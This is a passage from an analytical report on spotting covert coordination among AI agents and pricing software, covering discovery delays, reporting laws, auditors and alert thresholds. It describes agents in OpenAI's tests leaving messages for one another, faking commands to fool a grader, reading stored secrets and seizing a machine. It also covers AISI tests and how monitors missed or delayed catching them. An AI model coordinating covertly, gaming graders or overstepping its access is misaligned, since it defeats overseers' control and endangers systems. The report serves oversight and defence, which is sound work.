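| Recommendations accepted without review | Probably from 2017, going by vendors' claims | Yes, but the starting date is unclear | No figures | Doesn't apply, because the agents needed no approval |
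| Margins where all rivals use the software | About mid-2018 | From about 2013, when users charged more than other landlords | After agency mergers in 2014–2017, as lower ad revenue | Doesn't apply |

No sign would have given a clear early warning in all four cases. Monitoring messages between agents would miss a pricing program that never sends any, and agents that sell nothing have no margins to track.

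The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have had less evidence than OpenAI, because it was testing other companies' models and didn't have their training records. A staged test before its hacking challenge might have shown whether the agents tended to leave messages for each other.

The table makes the signs look more reliable than they are. It covers only cases in which researchers already suspected or knew of coordination, so it can't show how often the same signs appear in competitive markets or harmless training runs. Anyone who chooses signs after reading about an incident will also choose ones that fit it, and the next incident may involve a different kind of model, channel or goal.

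### From three days to twelve years

| Case | Starting point | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads | Auctions around the end of 2010 | Published study, 2023 | About 12 years |
| US rents | Software users charge more than other landlords, 2013 | Lawsuits, 2022 | About 9 years |
| German fuel | Pricing software spreads, 2017 | Working paper, 2020 | About 3 years |
| Agents on a German wiki | First links, 24 May 2026 | Researchers identify the activity, late August | About 3 months |
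| OpenAI's agents | First note, 12 May 2026 | Alert that led to a halt, 19 July | 68 days |
| AISI's tests | First unsanctioned behaviour, 25 July 2026 | Security staff notice, 28 July | 3 days |

These delays aren't strictly comparable. The delay for ads includes the time it takes to get private data and publish a paper. The delay for rents is measured only to the point when lawsuits against RealPage made allegations. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 of these lawsuits in 2022 and 2023. In the fuel market, margins probably rose about a year after the software spread, so drivers had been paying more for about two years when the working paper appeared.

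Even so, the difference between markets and AI tests is too large to be just a result of how terms are defined. OpenAI and AISI owned the systems the agents ran on, while economists had to reconstruct what firms had done from prices, bids and old client lists.

OpenAI owned the records but still didn't respond quickly. An internal team saw the message board in use around 26 May, about 14 days after the first note, and the other 54 days of the delay came after that. Better detection could have shortened only the first part.

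### Who has the data, and who must be told

The developer usually has the records of an agent's training and reasoning. A pricing vendor knows its clients, its code and how often people accept its recommendations. Landlords know their costs, and search engines and ad agencies know the bids. An outsider measuring margins in a market where all rivals use the same software may need data from three of these parties, none of whom has much reason to volunteer it.

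California now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

These duties mostly begin after serious harm. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and, according to the National Law Review, a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

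A message asking other agents for a file fits none of these categories, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the early signs in May. The commands its agents faked in July come closer to the deception category, although the fakes were meant to fool the test's automated grader.

California may also learn of early signs from the summaries that large developers must send the state every three months, which cover the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The public will learn much less, because the Office must restrict access to reports on internal use. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised totals of safety incidents once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

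The protection for employees may be the most useful provision for early warning. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, and the law forbids retaliation against staff who report risks, according to the National Law Review. An employee who had seen the message board in May could have used such a channel, but the report would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the tests had understood it.

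Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" must promptly tell the EU's AI Office about any serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so the duty might cover its part in the attack. But it ran only about 5% of the agents involved, so a report on those agents alone would leave out most of what happened.

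US states have also used their general investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A subpoena can uncover internal records that no reporting law covers, but these requests came after the break-in was public.

Outside auditors could look at the records earlier. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board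 committee meet by then to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments also don't mention coordination between agents. An auditor who sees only a company's policies could miss every sign discussed here. To measure and report these signs, an auditor would need training records, the ability to run unreleased models in groups, and permission to publish the results.

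### Why an alert needs a threshold

OpenAI's alert of 27 June was accurate and led staff to a message board, but nobody treated the board as a reason to act, so the alert had no effect on the test.

Setting a threshold means deciding in advance how likely an incident must be before someone acts. If pausing a test costs $50,000 and would prevent a $5 million incident, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of that incident is above 1% ($50,000 divided by $5 million).

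Suppose 20 of 10,000 tests would lead to an incident, and the alert sounds in 16 of those and 784 of the others. Only 2% of alerts are real, but staff should still pause every time, because the 800 pauses cost $40 million and prevent $80 million of damage. Without a rule requiring them to pause, staff who had seen dozens of false alarms in a row would probably start ignoring alerts, and each decision to ignore one would look reasonable at the time.

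OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and took control of one of the machines the test system ran on. The new rule would have required staff to pause the tests by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

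Slow changes need thresholds too, because a rising rate of serious messages over several weeks may never set off an emergency alert. OpenAI plans to set levels that would trigger immediate containment, changes during a training run, or changes before the next one, but its technical report gives no figures. If a company chooses the figures only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to set them just above its newest model's score.

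Restarting a test also needs a rule, because OpenAI resumed its tests in July before the leaders in charge knew about the message board. OpenAI says its new procedures will make clear who can approve a restart. These procedures would work better if that person also had to confirm that staff had explained the original alert.
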